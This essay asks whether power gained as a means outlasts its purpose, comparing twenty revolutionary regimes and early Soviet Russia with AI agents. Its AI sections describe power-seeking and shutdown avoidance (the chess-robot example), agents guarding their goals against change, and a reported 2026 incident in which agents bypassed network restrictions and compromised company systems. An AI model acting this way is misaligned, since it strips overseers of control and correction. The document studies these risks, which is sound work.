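# Whether power gained as a means outlasts its purpose, in revolutionary regimes and AI agents

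## The question and the terms it needs

Revolutionary movements take control of a state to change society, for example by giving land to peasants, abolishing private industry or putting the law under religious authority. These measures deprive other people of property or rank, and some of those people take up arms, often with help from foreign governments. Armed resistance provoked by a revolution's own measures is called counterrevolutionary reaction. The new rulers build an army and a political police to defeat it, and in some countries those organisations have kept growing long after the fighting stopped, while the rulers have still not achieved the society they promised. An outsider could conclude either that the rulers still want what they wanted at the start and need their power to get it, or that they now want power for its own sake.

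Which reading is right matters to people who study the risks of artificial intelligence. An AI agent is a program that pursues an objective over many steps, choosing actions such as running code or browsing the web with little human direction. A reward function is a rule that scores an agent's situations or actions, and training or planning tries to maximize that score. To be useful, agents need passwords, money, computing time and permission to act. Each is a form of power, which here means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes through resources, access, authority or force.

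The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in its *Preliminary Report* (2026), warned that the risk of losing control of AI agents grows significantly as they gain agency, and that current oversight cannot cope with systems that hide their intentions. In September 2026 the panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* examined an incident from earlier that year. During OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests, agents bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a human directing the individual steps. If agents can take power as a means to a task, it matters what they do with that power once they no longer need it for the task. Revolutions are among the best-documented cases of people taking power as a means.

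Entrenchment and displacement are separate claims about such cases. Entrenchment means that a holder keeps and extends the power it gained as a means, until the holder is hard to remove. Displacement means that the holder stops acting on the goal for which it gained the power. People tend to assert both at once, but either can occur alone. A government that holds power by force for fifty years while carrying out the land reform it promised is entrenched but still pursuing its goal. A party that abandons its programme in office and then loses the next election shows displacement without entrenchment.

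### Terminal and instrumental goals

Both definitions rest on an older distinction between ends and means. A terminal goal, also called a final or intrinsic goal, is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent wants only because it helps achieve something else. AISafety.info, an introductory website about AI risk, gives the example of a person who donates to an organisation that helps the poor. The donor's terminal goal is for people to live better, and donating is instrumental to it. If the donor learned that the money made nobody better off, they would stop donating.

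That last step supplies a test, because an instrumental goal depends on a belief that the means still works. If that belief ends, the goal should end too, and behaviour that continues needs another explanation. The test is harder to run for power than for donations, because power rarely stops being useful for something.

### Why very different goals make power useful

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) illustrates this with a robot whose only goal is to play chess, and which ends up behaving "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The robot picks whatever action is most likely to achieve its goal. It can't play chess if someone switches it off, so it acts to prevent that. It also gathers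 more space, time, energy and matter, because these would help with almost any goal, including chess, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting people in the process.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) called the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. Some instrumental goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of terminal goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's candidates include survival, better technology and resources. He disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file a tax return to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals, and nobody would say they have a drive to file it. On this argument, an agent likewise seeks power because it helps achieve other goals. Even an agent whose only terminal goal is to calculate the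 decimals of pi would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and, if it could, to eliminate potential threats to itself. A revolutionary government that hunts down its enemies could be acting for the same reason.

Bostrom argues that such an agent may keep acquiring resources even if it has no rivals and lacks the desire for status that partly drives people to accumulate wealth. It can always put spare resources into backups and defences, and where acquiring more takes little effort, it may go on strengthening its safeguards indefinitely, even when each addition achieves very little. A goal with an apparent end point does not guarantee that the agent will stop either. An agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips can make them and then use further resources to check repeatedly that it has really made 32. This holds only while checking has no relevant drawback and the agent has nothing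 better to do, and few human governments are in that position.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) hypothesised that capable agents that plan will, by default, have instrumental reasons to "gain and maintain" power. In a later essay, Carlsmith wrote that he had left the idea "too amorphous", and he listed conditions that must hold before an AI system seeks power in this way. Planning has to drive the agent's behaviour. The agent also has to care about outcomes far enough ahead for power to be useful; an agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to hack into extra computers. And the agent has to judge seeking power better overall than its best alternative, after weighing the chance of failure, how bad failure would be, and any aversion it has to the steps involved.

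The same calculation applies to deciding whether to give up power. It may favour entrenchment more strongly than it favours seeking power, since the holder has already run the risks of taking it. Researchers have since tried to specify mathematically exactly when the thesis holds, but Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, doubts that such a loosely defined notion yields real predictions.

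### What the argument implies for the original goal

For an agent that meets Carlsmith's conditions, then, instrumental convergence predicts that entrenchment will happen and displacement will not. The second prediction follows from another entry on Bostrom's list, goal-content integrity, which is the supposed interest of any goal-directed agent in keeping its present goals unchanged. An agent that keeps its present goals is more likely to serve them in the future, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books and then, through a mutation or a malicious suggestion, acquires the goal of burning them. Judged by its original goal, that change would be a disaster, so a capable agent would guard against it.

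Bostrom restricts the claim to terminal goals. An agent should revise its subgoals whenever it learns something relevant, and on this account power is a subgoal. A perfectly goal-directed agent therefore uses power for its terminal goal and gives it up when it no longer serves that goal. If a revolutionary party worked this way, any political police it still had after thirty years would be serving its original programme.

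Philosophers dispute goal-content integrity, and even its proponents allow exceptions. An agent might drop some of its goals to free the resources used to store them, or adopt a new goal because others can inspect its goals and will only make deals with a certain kind of agent. Another exception, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, is directly relevant to rulers with enemies. An agent in a conflict may gain by coming to value retribution, even when retribution harms the agent itself, and by letting its opponents see this change, which makes its threats credible. In that case, a rational agent under threat would deliberately adopt retribution as a terminal goal, so part of its defence would become something it wants for its own sake.

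### How a means could turn into an end

Displacement could also happen without anyone deciding on it. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, use the word intrinsification for the process by which an agent's instrumental goal becomes a terminal goal. Their example is money, which people want at first for what it buys. Because buying things feels good and usually involves money, the brain comes to link the two, until money alone produces the good feeling. They cite experiments in which receiving money activated the brain's reward system the way pleasant tastes do.

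Hendrycks and colleagues then apply the idea to reinforcement learning, which trains an AI model to repeat behaviours that earn a high score from a reward function. If gaining power repeatedly went together with completing its task, an agent might come to pursue power in general, beyond the forms of control the task required. An agent that began loyal could end up indifferent to the people it was supposed to help.

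They call their discussion of changing goals the most speculative part of their survey. This is fair, because the experiments they cite for the mechanism are on humans, and they extend it to AI agents by analogy between two kinds of learning. They also say the agent must keep adapting to its surroundings for its goals to change this way. A model whose internal settings stay fixed while it works could not acquire a new goal this way while working, though it could have done so during training.

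Goal-content integrity and intrinsification thus give conflicting predictions, but people call both "power-seeking", so it is easy to mistake evidence of entrenchment for evidence of intrinsification. Goal-content integrity assumes an agent that knows its goals, chooses among plans and can protect what it values. Intrinsification works through learning, which can change an agent without the agent choosing the change. If powerful agents entrench themselves but keep their goals, the danger lies in giving them bad goals or tasks that never end. If intrinsification is common, even a well-chosen goal gives little protection once the agent has spent long enough gathering power for it.

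In *Misguided power-seeking*, Brad Taylor (2026) raises a third possibility, that training may give a model a tendency to seek power that serves no further purpose. The model might then carry out dangerous steps in a plan that has no plausible chance of success. Power may never have been a means to anything for such a model. Finding that a model seeks power in an experiment therefore cannot show that a means has become an end without evidence that the same model once treated power as a means.

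### Five explanations and their predictions

When a holder keeps power longer than the purpose it was gained for seems to require, a change of goal is only one of five explanations.

The task may be unfinished. Remaking a society has no obvious endpoint, and Bostrom's paperclip maker can find something left to check even when its job is tiny. Or a threat may continue. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a person who wants to survive and cannot count on others to punish an attacker often has good reason to seek power, even without wanting it for its own sake.

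Different people may now hold the power. Founders die or are ousted, careerists join a party that hands out jobs, and the organisation's goal changes although no single member has changed their mind. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that competition could similarly change the goals of a population of AI agents by favouring agents with certain goals. Old behaviour may also continue by inertia, because nobody has closed the offices or cut the budgets. Finally, the same agent may have come to value power for its own sake, which is called intrinsification.

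An unfinished task or a continuing threat can explain entrenchment while the original goal stays in charge. A change of members, inertia and a change of goal all involve displacement, but only a change of goal turns a means into an end for the agent that first adopted it. The predictions diverge when circumstances change:

| Explanation | When the threat ends | When the task is complete | When new leaders take over |
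|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished task | Power stays, and more of it goes to the task | The holder gives power up or cuts it back | Little changes if the successors share the goal |
| Continuing threat | The holder relaxes its guard, perhaps after a delay | Power stays while the threat lasts | Little changes, since the successors face the same threat |
| Change of members | Power stays | Power stays and serves the newer members' goals | Conduct shifts as the membership does |
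| Inertia | Old measures run on, though nobody defends them hard | Old routines run on without a purpose | Routines survive unless the new leaders bother to stop them |
| Change of goal | Power stays, and the holder finds new grounds for it | Power stays, and the holder finds new tasks for it | The old leaders resist; the pursuit of power then eases, unless the successors value it for itself too |

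These predictions apply to AI agents as well as governments. For an agent, the matching events would be its operator withdrawing a threat to shut it down, marking its task complete, or handing the work to a different model.

The threat column refers to the threat as the holder of power perceives it, and rulers who have lived through one invasion may reasonably expect another for years. Rulers also help to create the threat. If a programme provokes a counterrevolutionary reaction, continuing it keeps creating enemies, and the unfinished task and the threat sustain each other without any change of goal. But a ruler who had come to value power for itself would have good reason to exaggerate the danger, so official warnings about enemies are weak evidence. Cases where outsiders could see the threat end, such as with the defeat of an army, are more useful.

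Timing helps distinguish a change of members from a change of goal. New members cannot explain a shift in conduct that happened while the founders were still firmly in charge. If the shift came only after the founders had gone, the turnover could explain it without assuming that the founders changed.

Inertia and a change of goal are the hardest pair to tell apart, because both predict that power will remain after the threat ends or the task is complete. They predict different behavior when keeping power becomes difficult or expensive. An office that runs on habit will usually close when someone cuts its budget. A holder that values power for itself will look for other money, even if it has to take it from the cause the office was set up to serve.

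## Twenty revolutionary regimes since 1900

Revolutionary regimes entrench themselves much more firmly than other dictatorships. The main evidence comes from *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, in which the political scientists Levitsky and Way (2022) asked why governments like Cuba's and Vietnam's outlived economic catastrophe, war and the collapse of the Soviet Union. They drew on statistics from an earlier article they wrote with two colleagues, *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle et al., 2020). They argue that revolutionary governments make powerful enemies early on by trying to remake society, and that those that survive the fight come out with a state that is very hard to overthrow.

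### How Levitsky and Way chose their cases

Levitsky and Way count a change of government as a social revolution only if it meets four conditions. A mass movement from outside the state must lead it, which rules out military coups. The movement must overthrow the old regime by violence. The old army and police must collapse, or withdraw if they belonged to a colonial power, so that the new rulers can build their own. And the new government must start transforming society by force, through measures that attack the core interests of powerful groups, such as seizing land, eliminating a social class or imposing religious rules on daily life.

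This narrow definition leaves out the protests that toppled Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines in 1986, because the state stayed intact, and Kemal Atatürk's Turkey, because officials inside the state led the changes. It also leaves out rebels who won power by force but did not attempt a radical transformation, as in Uganda.

To find revolutionary regimes, Levitsky and Way started from an existing list of 355 autocracies since 1900. They kept the governments that had come to power irregularly, had come from outside the state, and had tried to transform society. The list covers only regimes that lasted beyond the end of a calendar year, so they also checked 219 autocratic leaders who had held power for between a day and a year. This added two revolutionary governments, in Finland and Hungary, and brought the total to twenty. Seventeen of the twenty were left-leaning.

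| Outcome | Regimes |
|---|---|
| Fell within about five years | Finland (1918), Hungary (1919), Cambodia (1975–1979), Afghanistan (1996–2001) |
| Fell after 11 to 25 years | Nicaragua (1979–1990), Bolivia (1952–1964), Guinea-Bissau (1974–1999) |
| Fell after 45 years or more | Yugoslavia (1945–1990), Albania (1944–1991), Russia (1917–1991), Mexico (1915–2000) |
| Still in power in 2022 | China (since 1949), Vietnam (1954), Cuba (1959), Algeria (1962), Angola (1975), Mozambique (1975), Iran (1979), Eritrea (1993), Rwanda (1994) |

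### How long the regimes lasted

Seventy-one percent of the revolutionary regimes survived for thirty years or more, compared with 19% of other autocracies. In any given year, a revolutionary regime was barely a fifth as likely to break down as another autocracy. Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change Part II*, a summary of the 2020 article, gives an average lifespan of nearly 40 years for revolutionary autocracies and 15 for the rest.

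Strong ruling parties cannot fully explain why revolutionary regimes last longer than other autocracies. Most revolutionary regimes have such a party, and political scientists already knew that ruling parties help dictatorships survive. But revolutionary regimes were less than half as likely as other party-run autocracies to collapse in a given year. Some of their parties were also weak at the start. Cuba's Communist Party was founded six years after the revolution and held no congress for another decade.

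### How enemies made the regimes stronger

Most revolutionaries take over a state that has collapsed. Albania's revolutionaries had barely any state structures when their leader, Enver Hoxha, declared victory in 1944. From this weak position, revolutionaries attack landowners, foreign companies, religious authorities or neighbouring governments. Fidel Castro's government in Cuba had begun land reform by May 1959, within months of taking power. In the 1960s it tried to spread armed revolution across Latin America against the advice of its Soviet patrons.

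A counterrevolutionary reaction follows. The United States backed a campaign against Castro that culminated in the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. In Mozambique, the government's radical farm policies and its support for rebels in neighbouring Rhodesia led to a large insurgency at home, backed by Rhodesia and South Africa. Some neighbours attack because they fear the new government, and others to exploit its weakness. Civil or foreign war followed seventeen of the twenty revolutions, and revolutionary governments were nearly twice as likely as others to be involved in war.

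If the government survives, the threat leaves it with a united leadership. Leaders who think they will all fall together have good reason to support one another, and they treat defection as treason. Nobody defected from the Vietnamese Communist leadership during the war against the United States, or from Cuba's leadership during the economic crisis that followed the Soviet collapse.

Levitsky and Way argue that this picture holds despite mass purges. They say that several revolutionary regimes, including Cuba's and Vietnam's, had no purges at all. Even when leaders such as Stalin and Mao purged their colleagues on a huge scale, the leadership did not split, which suggests that it was unusually cohesive.

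The threat also produces large and loyal armies, police forces and intelligence services. Revolutionaries build these from scratch and staff them with fellow fighters, so the party's leaders and the army's commanders are often the same people. Only two of the twenty regimes, Bolivia's and Guinea-Bissau's, fell to their own soldiers. Lachapelle and colleagues estimated that, after allowing for wealth, economic growth, population and oil, coup attempts were about two-fifths less frequent in revolutionary regimes than in other autocracies.

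The evidence that revolution makes armies bigger is more mixed. Cuba's army grew from 5,000 soldiers to 300,000. But Lachapelle and colleagues compared six revolutionary countries' armies with estimates of their size had there been no revolution. They based each estimate on a weighted mix of other countries whose armies had been about the same size beforehand. Cuba's army was far larger than its estimate, Rwanda's was slightly larger, and Nicaragua's was almost exactly the expected size. The armies of Iran, China and Cambodia were smaller than estimated, although for China and Cambodia the match was poor even before the revolution. Revolutions therefore seem to make armies loyal more consistently than they make them large.

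War also gives a government an excuse and the means to destroy its rivals. Yugoslavia's Partisans eliminated the nationalist Chetniks, and Vietnam's Communists wiped out competing nationalist and religious organisations while they were fighting the French. Landowners, churches and village chiefs lost the money and standing that a later opposition could have used. Regimes were more vulnerable where such groups survived. When Algeria's economy faltered, the opposition organised through Islamic groups that the government had never destroyed.

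In China, Vietnam and Yugoslavia, much of the fighting came before the revolutionaries took national power, but Levitsky and Way argue that it hardened them in the same way.

### Three paths after the seizure of power

The sequence above is the path from radicalism to durability. About two-thirds of the twenty regimes survived a violent counterrevolutionary conflict.

A second group of regimes was just as radical, but their enemies destroyed them. Romanian troops with Allied backing ended the Hungarian Soviet Republic within months. The Taliban refused to break with al-Qaeda after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and an American intervention drove them from power. Finland's and Cambodia's revolutionary governments were also defeated militarily. All four countries were small and exposed to foreign intervention, though Levitsky and Way caution that four cases are too few to establish a rule.

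On the third path, revolutionaries start radical reforms and then scale them back to avoid a fight. Levitsky and Way put Algeria, Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau here. Guinea-Bissau is the most useful case because it can be compared closely with Angola and Mozambique, which also won independence from Portugal in the mid-1970s. In Democracy Paradox's *Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way on the Durable Authoritarianism of Revolutionary Regimes* (2022), a podcast interview, Way described how moderates in Guinea-Bissau pushed aside a faction that wanted to nationalise land, and then made peace with the Portuguese. At first Guinea-Bissau looked more stable than Angola and Mozambique, which both had insurgencies. But the party split, a coup followed in 1980, and the regime fell in 1999. The regimes in Angola and Mozambique were still in power when Way spoke.

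Algeria's government compromised too, and it survived. It went through two palace coups and a civil war along the way.

### Why compromise would have been safer

In their first years, many of these governments risked their power for their ideals, which is nearly the opposite of the familiar story of revolutionaries who become tyrants. They took on enemies largely because they were trying to carry out their programme, and those enemies later became the justification for their police and armies. Levitsky and Way conclude that this conduct "cannot be understood in strictly power-maximizing terms".

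Their reasoning starts from what weak new governments usually do. Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, brought nationalists, Marxists and religious conservatives into one coalition. Such governments also tend to reassure investors and seek recognition abroad. A ruler who wanted only security would have done the same, and in the podcast interview Levitsky called accommodation "entirely rational". Abolishing private property or provoking a stronger neighbour made sense only for a ruler who wanted to do so for reasons other than security.

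These governments often redistributed land before they had secured their position. Few of them can have planned the entrenchment that followed, which was largely a side effect of pursuing their goals. This finding fits poorly even with the idea of power as a means, since an overthrown government cannot reform anything and a careful planner might therefore be expected to secure its position first.

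Some leaders who appear to have sacrificed security may not have meant to. Levitsky and Way attribute the risk-taking mainly to ideology, but they also think that ideology distorts judgement and convinces leaders, often wrongly, that radical measures will succeed. A leader who cared only about power but was badly overconfident might have made the same choices. Foreign protection, such as Soviet support for Cuba, could also make a reckless policy less risky.

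Michael Albertus's *Explaining Patterns of Redistribution under Autocracy* (2015), a study of Peru, argues that attacking the old elite can also help a ruler hold on to power. A dictator who expropriates powerful landowners shows his supporters that he is loyal to them and gains resources he can use to reduce the threat from below. On this view, land reform can serve both a ruler's safety and his programme, so it doesn't reveal which he cares about more.

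But Peru's reformers were army officers who already controlled a working state, so they ran much less risk than revolutionaries with a makeshift militia. Albertus's argument also fits attacks on domestic landowners better than it fits quarrels with foreign powers. Castro, for example, could have redistributed land without trying to start revolutions across Latin America.

Levitsky and Way's claim covers the early measures and does not rule out that some leaders wanted power. They report broad agreement among scholars that Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot used purges mainly to concentrate power. A leader can take great risks for an ideal in one decade and kill his colleagues to protect his own position in another. His goal may have changed, but he could equally have wanted personal control all along and believed that the revolution depended on him.

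### What remains when the threat fades

If Section 1's continuing-threat explanation is right, a government should relax once the danger has passed. Revolutionary regimes relax only partly. Levitsky and Way find that leadership unity fades first, as enemies retreat and the founders die. Ambition and patronage then replace ideology and fear as the main things holding the elite together.

The security services last longer. In China, Vietnam and Cuba they kept their reach after most of the founding generation had gone, and China's gained new powers of surveillance. Officers seem to become less willing to shoot at crowds, because younger ones have less experience of war and are less committed to the revolution. Independent organisations, once destroyed, recover slowly or not at all. Mexico's organised opposition was still weak in the 1990s, some eighty years after the revolution.

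A continuing threat therefore cannot fully explain entrenchment. Levitsky and Way describe the shift from ideology to ambition as happening when one generation replaces another, so a change of members would explain it, although it resembles displacement. Inertia would explain why much of the apparatus survives. Neither explanation requires that any founder came to want power for its own sake.

Successors sometimes give power away, too. Way sees the end of the Soviet Union as a kind of suicide. The system was built to keep the party in power, and it faced almost no organised opposition in the 1980s until the party's own leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, weakened the party and loosened censorship, for reasons that Way calls a mystery.

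### How far the study can be trusted

Twenty cases is a small sample, and the main regressions contain only eighteen because Finland's and Hungary's governments were too short-lived to enter the dataset. Leaving out two of the quickest failures makes revolutionary regimes look more durable. When Lachapelle and colleagues added the two cases back, the estimated risk of breakdown in revolutionary regimes was still only about a third of the risk in other autocracies.

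They also removed the longest-lived revolutionary regimes one at a time. Without Mexico, the Soviet Union, China, Vietnam, Cuba and Algeria, the remaining regimes still had less than half the estimated risk of breakdown. When they also controlled for the type of regime, such as rule by a party or by the military, the effect was no longer statistically clear once the four longest-lived regimes were removed. This is a harsh test, since it discards the cases that fit the theory best. Revolutions also tend to produce party rule, so controlling for it hides part of a revolution's effect. Even so, a claim about revolutions in general depends quite heavily on a handful of countries.

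Communism might explain some of the durability. In a review of *Revolution and Dictatorship*, the book that contains Levitsky and Way's chapter, Dimitrov (2023) pointed out that only six of the twenty regimes fully developed a united elite, a strong and loyal coercive apparatus and a society without rival centres of power. Five were plainly communist: the Soviet Union, China, Vietnam, Cuba and Albania. Many scholars would also call the sixth, Angola, communist.

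Levitsky and Way also excluded thirteen regimes because foreign powers controlled them. Six of these were communist governments in Eastern Europe that had not come from revolutions, and Dimitrov thinks all of them except Poland's developed the same three strengths. If so, communist rule could produce those strengths without a revolution. The theory also does not easily explain Mozambique, Rwanda and Eritrea, whose regimes lasted without having all three, or Algeria, whose regime had only one.

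Lachapelle and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. When they controlled for communist rule, revolutionary regimes still lasted much longer than others. Levitsky and Way add that every communist regime that survived into the twenty-first century began in a violent revolution, whereas the Eastern European ones had all fallen. Dimitrov's point is a stronger objection to their explanation of how the regimes became durable than to their finding that the regimes were durable.

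The definition causes a more serious problem for the question of lost goals, because a government enters the sample only if it tried to transform society. Revolutionaries who promised a transformation but did nothing about it once in power would count as ordinary autocrats. The study therefore cannot show how often revolutionaries abandon their goals on gaining power, only what happened to those who began to pursue them. The danger of their early measures is still striking, because the definition did not require them to take such risks.

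Afghanistan shows that a regime's years in office don't measure how long the movement behind it survives. Levitsky and Way classify the Taliban regime of 1996–2001 as one that ended early, which is defensible because that regime did fall. But the movement held together for two decades without controlling the state, then retook the country in August 2021. Levitsky has said this looks like a new or second revolution.

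### What the revolutions delivered

A regime's age measures how entrenched it is, but not whether its rulers kept to their goals. Judging that requires evidence of what changed for the population.

Mark Beissinger, a political scientist at Princeton, called the consequences of revolutions "tremendously under-studied" in an interview with Ferenc Laczó, *Mark R. Beissinger* (2022). He has compiled data on 345 revolutionary episodes, using a broader definition than Levitsky and Way's. Fewer than a quarter were social revolutions, which he defines as aiming to transform a society's class structure. Successful social revolutions brought high levels of social equality and were very good at creating political order, but they also brought enormous losses of political freedom and more political killing.

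Beissinger compares them with what he calls urban civic revolutions, in which huge crowds fill a city's squares to remove a corrupt or repressive ruler. Ukraine's Orange Revolution of 2004 lasted about 17 days. Such revolutions increase freedom and accountability, at least for a time, but the new government inherits the old state and corruption barely changes. Their governments also tend not to last. In *What's New in Revolutions?*, a review of Beissinger's book, Tarrow writes that its most dramatic finding is that successful urban revolutions are shorter-lived than successful agrarian ones.

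The types of revolution that changed society most also tended to last longest. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that revolutionaries must choose between keeping power and pursuing their goals. Beissinger explains that a long civil war gives a movement time to teach its members an ideology and select the committed ones, while a crowd that gathers in two weeks includes anyone who wants the ruler gone. The same discipline would help a government both carry out its programme and stay in office. However, Tarrow doubts that every revolution fits neatly into one type, and comparing such different countries cannot separate the effect of the revolution from the effects of their other differences.

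In *The Impact of Revolution on Social Welfare in Latin America* (1982), the sociologist Eckstein tried to deal with that last problem by pairing each of four countries that had a revolution with the Latin American country it had most resembled beforehand: Mexico with Brazil, Bolivia with Ecuador, Cuba with the Dominican Republic, and Peru with Colombia. She then compared land ownership, income, health care and nutrition within each pair over the same years. If Mexico and Brazil had changed in the same way, for example, Mexico's revolution would probably not be the reason.

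The kind of economy that the revolutionaries set up mattered most for land, income and health care. Cuba's government owned most of the economy and did not need to keep private investors happy, so it could redistribute wealth downward more easily and was freer to redesign health care, though it did not always direct its resources to the poor. In the countries that kept a capitalist economy, revolution did not change incomes in favour of the lowest earners. Eckstein acknowledged that the pairs are imperfect, and Cuba's was the weakest match. Her sample also includes Peru's military reformers, whom Levitsky and Way would not count as revolutionaries.

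Neither Beissinger's outcomes nor Eckstein's include schooling, so they don't show whether revolutions expanded education faster than it would have grown anyway. The evidence on equality and land is better, and it counts against the claim that revolutionaries typically abandon their goals once they take power. Several delivered a good part of what they had promised, though a terrible number of people lost their freedom or their lives in the process.

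Even a lasting gain in equality doesn't show whether displacement came later. Peasants may still hold land that a government redistributed in its first three years when, thirty years later, its rulers no longer care about them. Dating that change requires following a single regime over time and comparing what its rulers did while they were in danger with what they did once they were safe.

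## Soviet Russia from 1917 to 1932

Russia suits that kind of comparison. Vladimir Lenin's Marxist party, the Bolsheviks, announced its aims within hours of seizing power on 7 November 1917, and its later changes of course have exact dates. The main military danger was over by November 1920, when the Bolsheviks had driven out the last of the White armies, which had fought to overthrow them in the civil war. If the party had adopted its harshest measures only to survive that war, it should have begun to drop them afterwards.

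### What the Bolsheviks promised

The first announcement listed four aims: an immediate offer of peace, the abolition of landlords' property, workers' control over production, and government by soviets, councils elected by workers, soldiers and peasants. A second appeal the same day promised that the Constituent Assembly, an elected body that was to settle Russia's constitution, would meet on schedule. It also promised full democracy in the army and the right of every nation in the old empire to decide its own future. *First Decrees of Soviet Power* (Akhapkin, 1970), a Soviet collection of the new government's laws, contains both texts.

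The attack on private capital came from the party's longer programme. Lenin (1917), in *The Tasks of the Proletariat in the Present Revolution*, better known as the April Theses, called for nationalising all land and for a single national bank. He wanted to abolish the police, the standing army and the bureaucracy, and to let voters dismiss officials at any time. He also wrote that introducing socialism was not the immediate task.

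The party held these aims in different ways. Its Decree on Land let each village choose between household, communal and co-operative farming. Avrich (1970), in *Kronstadt 1921*, points out that the Bolsheviks borrowed this policy from the Socialist Revolutionaries, the party closest to the peasants, and that Lenin thought he needed the peasants' support to win power and keep it. In the April Theses, Lenin had instead called for a large model farm on each big estate, under public control. Letting peasants farm as they liked therefore looks like an instrumental goal for Lenin, and large-scale socialist farming looks closer to his final goal.

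### Decisions before the full civil war

The party quickly signed an armistice with Germany. Under the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, ratified in March 1918, Russia gave up huge territories to leave the First World War. The party also nationalised the banks in December 1917 and large-scale industry in June 1918.

The government began restricting political freedom just as quickly. Two days after taking power, it gave itself the right to close hostile newspapers. It called the measure temporary and promised in the decree to restore complete press freedom, within the law, as soon as the new order was secure. This promise is unusually useful for testing the government's motives because it set out in advance when the restriction should end.

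On 20 December 1917 the Soviet of People's Commissars founded the Cheka, the regime's first political police. *Establishment of the Cheka* (1917) limited it to preliminary investigations and required it to hand suspects to a revolutionary tribunal. A 1918 statute, the Central Executive Committee's *All-Russian Cheka Created*, let it keep its own military units and gave its local branches jurisdiction over all cases of counter-revolution, profiteering and crime.

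The Constituent Assembly, in which the Socialist Revolutionaries had won a majority, met on 18 January 1918, and the government dissolved it the next day. In 1917 Lenin had attacked the previous government for failing to set a date for the assembly. The Central Executive Committee's *Dissolution of the Constituent Assembly* (1918) argued that the parties had drawn up their candidate lists before the revolution, so voters could not choose between the left and right wings of the Socialist Revolutionaries. It accused the majority parties of waging open war on the soviets. But it also argued that parliaments had outlived their usefulness, a reason unrelated to any danger the government faced. Lenin had already written in April 1917 that a parliamentary republic would be a step backwards from the soviets. When he defended the closure, opponents in the hall shouted "Dictator", according to Seventeen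 Moments in Soviet History's *Newspapers on the Constituent Assembly* (1918).

Workers' control lasted little longer. A decree of 27 November 1917 gave elected factory committees access to their employers' accounts and made the committees' decisions binding on owners. Siegelbaum writes in *The Organization of Laboring and Exploited People* that this made the committees the real administration of the factories. Brinton describes how the government soon placed the committees under a national council with heavy trade union representation, then absorbed that council into its new economic ministry. In January 1918 the first national congress of trade unions resolved that unions should become instruments of the state.

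By the spring of 1918 the government had given individual railway managers what Lenin called dictatorial powers. In April he argued that large-scale machine industry needs thousands of people to follow a single will, as an orchestra follows its conductor, and that where workers lacked discipline, the person in charge might have to be a dictator. This defense did not rely on the war. By the end of 1920 single managers ran most large factories.

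These decisions came before the civil war reached its full scale in the summer of 1918. The government already faced a real threat, though a much smaller one than it faced later. In *Why the Cheka was Created*, Latsis (1921), one of the Cheka's own leaders, describes officials sabotaging the ministries, officers staging one uprising after another, and railway workers planning a strike.

### Terror and requisitioning

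The Red Terror fits the continuing-threat explanation better. In late August 1918 an assassin killed Moisei Uritsky, the Cheka's chief in Petrograd, and another attacker wounded Lenin. In September the government authorised the Cheka to step up operations against its enemies. The Cheka executed more than five hundred people in Petrograd alone. Siegelbaum, in *State-Building*, gives an official figure of 6,300 executions in twenty provinces during 1918, and thinks it is probably too low.

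War also shaped the economy. Under what became known as War Communism, armed squads took grain from peasants to feed the cities and an army that grew to about five million. The squads were supposed to leave families enough to eat, but Lenin later admitted that they sometimes took some of that too. By one estimate that Avrich cites, peasants hid more than a third of the 1920 harvest. They also sowed less, and the area under crops in European Russia fell to three-fifths of its 1913 level. Avrich has little doubt that requisitioning saved the government from defeat, but it also turned the peasants against the party that had given them the land.

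### March 1921

By the winter of 1920–21 the Bolsheviks had signed an armistice with Poland and peace treaties with their Baltic neighbours, and were holding trade talks in London and Rome. The Allies had lifted their blockade. In February 1921 the Bolsheviks were strong enough to invade Georgia and remove its socialist government, even though they had promised every nation in the empire the right to secede.

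At home, hunger and disease had killed millions, and strikes broke out in Petrograd. In *The Kronstadt Uprising of 1921*, a history written in the 1930s, Ida Mett (2023) argues that workers had reluctantly set aside their demands for equality and freedom because they found them hard to reconcile with war. That reason no longer applied once the fighting stopped.

Sailors at Kronstadt, the island fortress that guarded Petrograd, revolted at the start of March. Kronstadt's sailors had helped the Bolsheviks take power in 1917, and much of what the rebels demanded was what the Bolsheviks had offered that year. Their fifteen demands, reproduced in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Demands of the Kronstadt Insurgents* (1921), included new elections to the soviets by secret ballot, freedom of speech for workers, peasants and left-wing parties, and the release of socialist prisoners. They also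 wanted peasants to be free to do as they saw fit with their land, provided they hired no labour, a condition that also appears in the Decree on Land. The sailors did not ask for the Constituent Assembly or for the return of large private businesses.

The government called the rebels puppets of the Whites and sent an army across the ice. According to von Geldern's *Kronstadt Uprising*, the army had about 45,000 troops by the final assault, which ended the revolt on 18 March. Many rebels died in the fighting, and the government executed or imprisoned many of the survivors.

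The party held its Tenth Congress in Moscow during the fighting. On 15 March Lenin presented a plan to replace grain seizures with a tax in kind, which would leave peasants a surplus. He had drafted an early version in February, before the Kronstadt revolt, but the revolt surely made the plan more urgent. The tax became the first step of the New Economic Policy, or NEP, which brought back private trade and small private businesses. On 16 March the congress ordered every organised group within the party that had its own platform to dissolve immediately, and threatened to expel members who disobeyed.

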